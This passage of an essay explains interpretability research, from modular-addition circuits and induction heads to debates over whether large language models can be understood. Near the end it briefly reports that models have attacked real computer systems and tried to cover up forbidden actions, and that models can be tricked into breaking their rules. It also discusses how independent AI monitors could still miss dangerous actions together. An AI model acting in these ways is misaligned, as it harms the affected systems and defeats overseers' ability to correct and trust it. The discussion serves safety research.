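*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one procedure related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets someone split a sum into easier ones. For example, modulo 15, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3 and 4 on division by 5, and 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that fits both. A prime such as 113 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that each frequency instead narrows the answer to a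 group of numbers close together on its circle, and that only the right answer is in every group.

They also showed that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90 per cent chance of putting the right answer ahead of every other by a tenth of the maximum score. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five.

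Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues had defined it, does not arise naturally in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks and two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the supposed clock had the same flat disc of halfway points in its first feed-forward layer as the pizza. Yip and colleagues had already found that the outputs of pizza networks can look like those of a clock because the networks use extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, which compensate where the halfway point is too near the centre.

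These networks probably share one operational principle, which is to turn numbers into angles, combine the angles, and add the scores from several frequencies so that only the right answer scores well on all of them. How they combine the angles can vary, just as two pendulum clocks can have different escapements. The choice of frequencies and the number of units for each belong to the configuration or the detailed design. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes a similar point about modular addition, that many different circuits can implement a given algorithm.

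### Building an adder by hand

The account of modular addition meets all four parts of the test for an operational principle. It meets even the hardest part, because researchers have confirmed failures that it implies. Another check is whether someone can use the account to build a working network without training.

*Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives explicit weights for a network that adds by the trigonometric identities. It obtains products from squares, since

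xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and approximates each square with eight units whose outputs form a chain of straight lines. The design needs 36 units for each possible answer, or 4,068 for addition modulo 113. The trained network managed with 512, so the hand-built one proves that the principle works without reproducing the economical arrangement that training found.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) started from trained networks instead. Their training data had so many wrong labels that the networks could not learn to add, and their accuracy was 0.40 per cent. The researchers extracted the offsets of the waves in the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8 per cent. This is good evidence that the trained weights contained most of the mechanism. But because an idealised copy can succeed where the original fails, a hand-built network shows only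 that a mechanism could do the task. Experiments on the trained network are needed to show that it uses that mechanism.

He and colleagues proved that, during training in a simplified setting, the frequencies of these waves compete within each unit, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned comes to dominate. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that theorists have not fully explained why training produces waves, and criticises an earlier analysis for assuming from the start that waves were the right description.

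### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism in language models is for continuing a pattern that has already appeared in the text. An attention layer usually has several heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, describe how two heads in different layers work together. Suppose the text so far is "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada", and each word is one token:

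1. At "Lovelace", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token before it and adds a record that this token was "Ada".
2. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer produces a query for positions that follow an "Ada". The key at "Lovelace" matches.
3. The later head copies "Lovelace" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is the induction head. It works even on names that never appeared in training, and on random tokens.

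The account implies that an ordinary network with only one attention layer cannot do this, because its keys contain no record of the previous token, and such networks did not form induction heads. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the key before it, which provides the information that normally comes from the earlier head. With this change, one-layer networks became much better at using earlier text. This comes close to building the mechanism by hand, since people designed one of its parts and left the rest to training.

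The way induction heads work also implies that they will cause some mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Once induction heads had formed, a model became worse at predicting "Potter" there, because it gave more probability to another "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly early in training, to about 0.4, which means the model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

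In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this improvement. The researchers could also read the mechanism from the weights. The evidence was weaker in small models with feed-forward layers, where some of the improvement might come from attention and feed-forward layers acting together.

For their largest models, of up to 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues had no ablations, only the coincidence in timing, based on as few as 15 snapshots, and some striking examples. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. But the coincidence in timing might arise because models learn to combine their layers in many ways at about the same time, with induction heads being just one result.

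A further difficulty is that Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in large models by their behavior on repeated random tokens, which shows what the heads do but not how they do it. In OpenAI's GPT-2, they saw evidence of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it. So two heads can have the same function but different operational principles.

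*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence by testing language models on artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion weights also did much worse without them but still beat chance, so it probably had some other way of predicting the sequences. These experiments provide causal evidence, but only for one artificial task and for models much smaller than the largest that Olsson and colleagues studied.

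Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explain how induction heads form in a simplified two-layer Transformer. They found that the training time required grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the training time.

### Proof length as a measure of understanding

An explanation of a network can sound convincing and still leave out much of what the network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much is left out by using the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same bound, or a higher bound from a proof of the same length.

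They tried this on 151 small attention-only networks that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower. In the list 50, 49, 10, 3, the 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention. In 50, 49, 49, 49, it gets only 53 per cent, so such lists leave little room for error. The copying is also unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the largest number is that small in only about one list in 7,000.

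The simplest proof ignores all this and tries every list:

| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million lists | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the main paths through the network separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation of attending and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The 70 per cent is the minimum accuracy that the proof guarantees, not the share of lists the network actually gets right. The explanation describes the weights only approximately, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst possible way. They mostly do not, but nobody has a short explanation of why, which Gross and colleagues consider the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks whose weights fitted the explanation more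 closely.

Proof length also gives a reason to reject the description of the digit reader as 79,510 numbers and a list of multiplications, because the only proof that description supports is to run the network on every input. Yip and colleagues used the same standard to show that their account of the feed-forward layer was an advance. It let them bound the layer's errors with work proportional to its number of weights, without trying every pair of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method because it rewards accuracy and simplicity together.

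Even a short proof differs from an operational principle. It guarantees how often the network is right, but a reader may have to study it closely to learn what any part of the network is for. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

### Small tasks with known answers

Researchers chose these tasks because they are easy to study. They can test a network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers, whereas a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Each network also does only one job, and Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to explain theirs.

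Existing mathematics also helped. Waves and angles are a standard way to describe addition modulo a number, so once the researchers noticed repeating patterns, they knew which identities to look for.

Textbook mathematics can mislead researchers about how a network works. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113 numbers and extended the explanation to other operations, including combining permutations (reorderings of a list). This explanation was mathematically natural and had experimental support, but, as McCracken and colleagues recount, other researchers later found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions.

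McCracken and colleagues also had to revise their expectations, having first looked for the exact Chinese remainder theorem in networks with a composite modulus. The networks favoured frequencies that matched the factors, but often learned only one of these, along with others that did not match. The researchers cannot explain why some one-layer networks use every available frequency, while adding a layer or a trainable embedding reduces the number to a handful. Although the mathematics of the task is more than 1,500 years old, they also do not know how many units each frequency requires.

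## Whether a large language model has an operational principle that could be stated

Large language models do far more than the small networks that add numbers. They can translate a letter, correct a program or explain a tax rule. Anthropic's researchers wrote of these models in late 2025, on the company's interpretability research site *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

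Addition is a good first example because it is simple and has been well studied. Several teams have examined it in models not trained specifically for arithmetic, and they arrived at three different accounts of how the models add.

### Three accounts of how language models add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models with between 6 and 70 billion weights. Their main example is Llama3-8B, which has 8 billion weights and represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. They used activation patching to find the parts of a model that affect its answers. They ran the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the output of a single layer or attention head with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the swap moved the model's answer towards the answer to the second problem, that part carried information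 the answer depended on.

A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model compute the answer. When the researchers set everything outside this circuit to its average value, the circuit preserved 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. In each of the 16 later layers, about 200 units (called neurons), or 1.5 per cent of the layer's total, were enough.

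Each important neuron works like a crude rule. One fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others fire under different conditions, such as when the first number is even. Suppose the problem is 226 − 68, and one neuron raises every answer from 150 to 180 while another raises every answer ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and a few more rules would single out the correct answer, 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules don't depend on one another and their order doesn't matter.

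A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this sort. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule cut accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other rules still pushed the model towards the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons in each layer, chosen for the particular problem, cut accuracy almost to zero, even in snapshots from early in one model's training.

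The account is much worse at predicting mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more applicable neurons, on average, than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that the model fails when too few rules apply. The neurons added only slightly less to the right answer's score in the failed cases. So the account describes the parts, their functions and how they combine, but someone who knows it still cannot tell which subtractions Llama3-8B will get wrong.

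Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models, including two of the same four, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models place each number on what they call a generalized helix. It consists of a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further out, and four circles that a number goes round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add, the model combines the angles, much as the small modular-addition networks do. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

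| Steps per turn | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195. With perfect precision, the largest circle and the line would be enough, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of ten they are 36 degrees apart, so a small error is much less likely to change the last digit.

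Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the procedure through the 28 layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers.

They tested this by patching in the fitted helix instead of the model's real activations for the first number. The real activations raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. A standard statistical summary with the same nine dimensions raised it by only 6.13, so the helix does more than compress the data. But the helix did worse than that summary at dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The patching experiments also used only sums that GPT-J got right, and it gets about a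 fifth of sums wrong.

The third account comes from Anthropic (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. Researchers first train a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using "features", artificial units that are each active on few inputs and ideally represent one recognisable thing. For a single prompt, they then draw a graph of how strongly each active feature raised or lowered the others. When the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates that the sum is about 92. The other uses only the last digits and has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

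When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. It probably copied that description from explanations in its training text, so asking a model how it works can't replace examining it.

All three groups measured how much their methods capture, but they measured different things:

| Account | Parts | Share | What the share refers to |
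|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Neurons that each apply one rule | 96% | Performance left when only the circuit keeps working |
| Helix | Four circles and a line | 86% | Effect of the fitted helix compared with the real activations |
| Parallel paths | Features for rough size and for last digits | About 50% | How often the imitation network picks the same next token as the model, on varied text |

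The 96 per cent shows that Nikankin and colleagues found the right region of the model, not that their rules explain 96 per cent of what happens there. The figure for attribution graphs looks worse than the others, but it covers text in general, not just arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. A neuron that fires for results ending in 5 responds to one place on the circle of ten, and a neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 responds to a stretch of the line. The rough estimate in the attribution graph could come from the line and the largest circle, and the last digit from the circle of ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe individual neurons in terms of the helix, so the rules may be descriptions of the same helix at the level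 of single neurons.

Researchers still disagree about whether one procedure organises the rules a language model uses for arithmetic. The model's mistakes could help settle this. If it estimates the size of the answer and works out the last digit separately, a poor estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 or 105 for 36 + 59. A loose collection of rules would probably produce less regular errors.

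### What individual neurons do

Explaining addition covers very little of what a language model does. To explain more, researchers need parts whose functions they can identify throughout the model, and for several years most believed neurons were unsuitable because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron, in an image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

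In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. They found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original evidence for superposition, which the essay calls a misreading. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, it estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of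 neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

Part of the difference comes from what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see these jobs as related, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might not. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as one job, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

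The companion paper provides firmer tests. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a description, a second AI model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a rough description such as "place names" would often pass it. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones an AI model had predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The second result is more useful here because it concerns what the neuron contributes to the model, not just what makes it fire.

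In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' contributions directly. A neuron may fire on many kinds of text, but it always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running total, scaled up or down and sometimes with the signs reversed. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, but it promotes the word "John" for both.

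Researchers found that the model they studied usually gets a fact wrong only after they change many of its neurons, but most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. So the knowledge is spread across many neurons, as supporters of superposition had thought, but people can still interpret it.

The remaining difficulty is the number of parts. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations from most of the feed-forward part of their model, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.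 Even if every one of these neurons has a clear description, explaining how the model chose one token would require about 286,000 descriptions.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a response to the Goodfire work, argues that how interpretable a model looks depends on the prompts people give it. Interpretability research began partly to anticipate bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and descriptions that fit ordinary text may not fit those situations.

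Other researchers have tried to describe the whole model without analyzing its neurons. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, Anthropic's July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" reports that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing beneath them. This at least has the right form for an operational principle, since it divides the whole into a few parts with different jobs. But "automatic processing" covers most of the model, and the description would need much more detail before anyone could use it to predict a failure.

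### The argument from length

Some people think that no amount of further work will produce an operational principle for a whole language model. Put together from several writers, their argument is as follows:

1. An operational principle has to be short enough for a person to grasp and use.
2. A large model's behaviour rests on so many separate learned regularities that any faithful account of it would be nearly as long as the model.
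3. Therefore the model as a whole has no operational principle.

Lillicrap and Kording's argument about the training recipe depends on much the same second premise. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott give a more recent version in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that someone can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or a paragraph, so the explanation would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model.

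*the limited upside of interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion from computational irreducibility, the idea that for some systems, no method predicts the outcome faster than running the system. The essay suggests that an advanced AI system interacting with the world is probably one of these, so any simpler model of it could make only limited predictions.

The first premise is sound, and it is the reason for rejecting a list of 79,510 numbers as an explanation of the digit reader. The second premise also has good support, including the thousands of arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B and the 286,000 neurons per token in the largest Gemma model.

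But the conclusion does not follow. The second premise is about everything the model does, and a short account of how something works need not list its contents, as with the encyclopedia. Nobody can reproduce all of Llama3-8B's answers from a paragraph, but Nikankin and colleagues' explanation of those answers fits in one: many neurons each make the answers that match one pattern more likely, and the right answer usually matches the most patterns. The principle does not include the long list of patterns.

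Hendrycks and Hiscott have a better argument. They write that much of a model's size serves to handle cases that no simple rule covers. A short account leaves out these exceptions, which are often the dangerous cases. In the addition example, the short account did not show which problems the model would get wrong. A brief and correct account can therefore still not meet the fourth part of the test, which is to state when the device will fail.

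### Levels, shared circuits and AI assistants

A coal-fired power station also has far more parts than anyone can keep in mind. Engineers understand it by levels. At the top, a boiler makes steam, which turns a turbine, which drives a generator. To learn how the turbine works, someone can go down a level to its rotors, blades and bearings. If each part consists of ten smaller ones, six levels are enough for a million parts, and an engineer tracing a fault from top to bottom has to consider only about sixty parts. So the first premise limits the length of each explanation, but not their total length.

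Philosophers of science have long described mechanisms as nested, with each part containing a smaller mechanism. They also hold that an explanation can stop at whatever level the people asking for it accept without further explanation. A power engineer, for example, seldom needs to know about the atoms in a turbine blade. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies these ideas to neural networks.

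The comparison with a power station depends on the device having separable parts. Steam reaches the turbine through a few pipes, so an engineer can study the turbine and ignore everything about the boiler except the steam it delivers. In a Transformer, every layer adds its output to one running total, and any later layer can use any of it. A group of neurons that matters for arithmetic may also matter for dates and prices. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a clear account of what a network's units of computation are, and that they have treated this as a detail although it is the main problem. Until someone finds suitable intermediate levels of description, the power station shows that a huge device can have a usable explanation, but leaves open whether a language model has one.

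Knowing every part may not be enough to understand the whole. Two telephone features can each work as described and still interact in a way nobody expected. Descriptions of neurons are also only approximate, and an explanation that combines thousands of them combines their errors. Language models also show self-repair. When a researcher switches off one part, later parts sometimes make up for the loss, so the experiment makes that part look less important than it is.

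But the same circuits may appear in many tasks, which would make a complete account much shorter than the second premise implies. Induction heads are useful wherever a text repeats itself. Anthropic found that the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the year of a journal from its volume number. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each arithmetic operation were unique to it, so more than half served at least one other operation. Nobody has yet measured how many circuits are shared across all of a model's abilities, and the second premise cannot be settled without that measurement.

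Size causes most of these problems, and they would not disappear if developers gave up neural networks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* gives the example of a diagram in which rain and a sprinkler both make a pavement wet. The diagram is easy to follow because its parts are labelled. If random strings replaced the labels, the mathematics would be the same, but a reader would have to work out what each part stands for, as with a neuron. A commenter replied that the number of unlabelled parts still matters, since a system with five is clearly easier to understand than one with 5,000, though one with a trillion is hardly easier than one with a quadrillion.

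A complete account of how a large language model works might be too long for people to follow but not for a computer. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay from December 2025, proposes training AI assistants to understand other models. One design has two parts. The first reduces the model's activations to a short list of concepts that people can read, and the second uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. Training rewards correct answers, so the list has to contain the information needed to give them.

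Whether this would count as having an operational principle depends on who has to know the principle. An engineer who trusts the assistant because its answers have been right so far has an empirical design rule about the assistant. The assistant is also a trained network, and nobody could say how it works either. But if its answers are short claims that people can check, such as "switching off these twelve neurons will stop the model from flattering the user", each confirmed claim becomes part of people's own account of the model, regardless of what produced it.

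### Whether to keep trying

Researchers who accept most of this evidence still disagree about what to do next. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of understanding networks completely. Gao says the alternatives are like debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, where it is easy to form a mistaken picture from the little information each printout gives. A debugger lets the programmer inspect everything, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of whether it will work on future systems, or at least some warning before it fails.

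Gao argues that the field is progressing because explanations have become much smaller. A 2022 study explained how the model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not cover the feed-forward layers. Gao and colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in new models trained to have few connections, not in existing ones. Gao hopes that the method will lead to a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model of 2018, and that studying it would reveal recurring patterns to look for in larger models.

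Gao acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker ones. Complete understanding "might not even be possible", Gao writes, but is worth a large bet. A commenter on the essay objected that the world is very detailed, that AI systems absorb much of the detail, and that no person can hold it all. To answer even one narrow question, researchers would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns the answer.

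The standard in that last point is too high. Nobody can rule out every hidden influence on an aircraft either, and engineers still have a good account of how it flies. The point counts against complete understanding as a goal, but an operational principle doesn't require complete understanding.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up ambitious reverse-engineering for now. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains that the team now works on problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI turns out well, chooses problems that suit its skills, and judges progress by measurable results. Nanda led the 2023 study of modular addition, which found one of the clearest operational principles known in a trained network, but he evidently did not expect the same approach to succeed soon on large models.

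Hendrycks and Hiscott would go further and reduce the resources that the whole field receives. They point to a DeepMind study that took months to find a group of parts in Chinchilla involved in a single task. Those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and to adjust those patterns directly. Meteorologists, they note, similarly do not follow every molecule in the air.

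The neuron findings of 2026 weaken the part of this case that says neurons respond to too many unrelated things to have neat explanations. They do not affect the complaint that the research has had little practical use. The comparison with weather forecasting also supports the case less than it seems to, because forecasters need to know what the weather will do, but weather has no purpose and therefore no operational principle that they could miss.

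Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that over the past year the team had moved away from its main long-term aim, fully understanding the mechanisms of models, towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's main reasons are that safety work is urgent, not that full understanding is impossible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it.

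### What safety engineers would need

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), worked from 2015 to 2021 as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Byrnes (2026), in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, describes how such teams make something that has to work the first time:

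- They know exactly what the device should do, and in what conditions.
- They have models that run from the tolerances of the components up to the performance of the whole, and that firmly predict success.
- They test the device in order to collect measurements, not just to see whether it passes, and compare these with the models. A mismatch reveals something that the models have left out.

The second item is a quantitative operational principle. The solar instrument worked inside the sun's atmosphere even though nobody could test it there first. The team tested it separately for heat, vacuum and radiation, and used the models to predict what would happen there.

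Byrnes thinks that developers of AGI are nowhere near this, since they lack the first item as well as the second. Engineers can specify that a sensor must report a quantity every few milliseconds to within a certain error. They could not specify in the same way what an AI system should do to found and run a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have told Bezos in 1994 how to run a cloud computing business, because the business did not exist, and an AI system would be valuable because it could work out such things for itself. Byrnes suggests that a specification would have to concern the system's motives instead of its actions, but says he does not know how to write one.

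An obvious reply is that developers can test a system thoroughly and fix whatever goes wrong. One commenter suggested aiming for a success rate of 99.99 per cent on narrow tasks, such as resisting a certain kind of attack. Statistics gives an idea of the cost. If a system fails once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it gets through n attempts without a failure is

0.9999ⁿ

which falls to 5 per cent at about 30,000. So a tester needs some 30,000 attempts without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that the system is at least that good. For a computer program, this is affordable.

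However, the calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Byrnes disputes this. He compares the proposal to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track, where it may be 99.99 per cent reliable, and then driving it fast in cold rain, where it may be useless. He observes that language models are often reliable at a particular task but still go wrong in strange situations, and that after years of work people can still trick every model into breaking its rules. Developers can safely test an AI system only while it has little power, so the tests will always leave out how it behaves when it has a great deal. The propeller charts had the same weakness at high tip speeds, but engineers could at least test propellers at those speeds in flight.

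Byrnes's argument is strongest for the systems he has in mind, which would act alone for years in a changing world, and weaker for a model that summarises documents, because tomorrow's documents will be much like today's. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also draws lessons for AI safety frameworks from traditional critical systems, such as aircraft flight control. Aviation engineers ask for more evidence as the consequences of failure get worse, and the same approach would let developers rely on testing alone for less dangerous uses.

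Partial knowledge of a model can also expose problems that testing misses. Some developers try to make models forget dangerous information, then test whether the models can still answer questions about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had been treated this way to remove knowledge of cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A developer who saw only the test results would have thought the model safe. The same neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as a classifier trained for that task.

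Another of Byrnes's commenters proposed relying on redundancy, as engineers do when they build reliable systems from unreliable parts. If each of three AI monitors misses one dangerous action in a thousand, and they fail independently, all three will miss the same action only once in a billion. But three copies of one model have identical weights, so the others will probably miss any action that one misses, and the combined miss rate could stay close to one in a thousand. Different models would help only if they fail for different reasons. Developers can estimate this by counting shared mistakes in tests, but to predict it for situations they have not tested, they would need to know how the monitors work.
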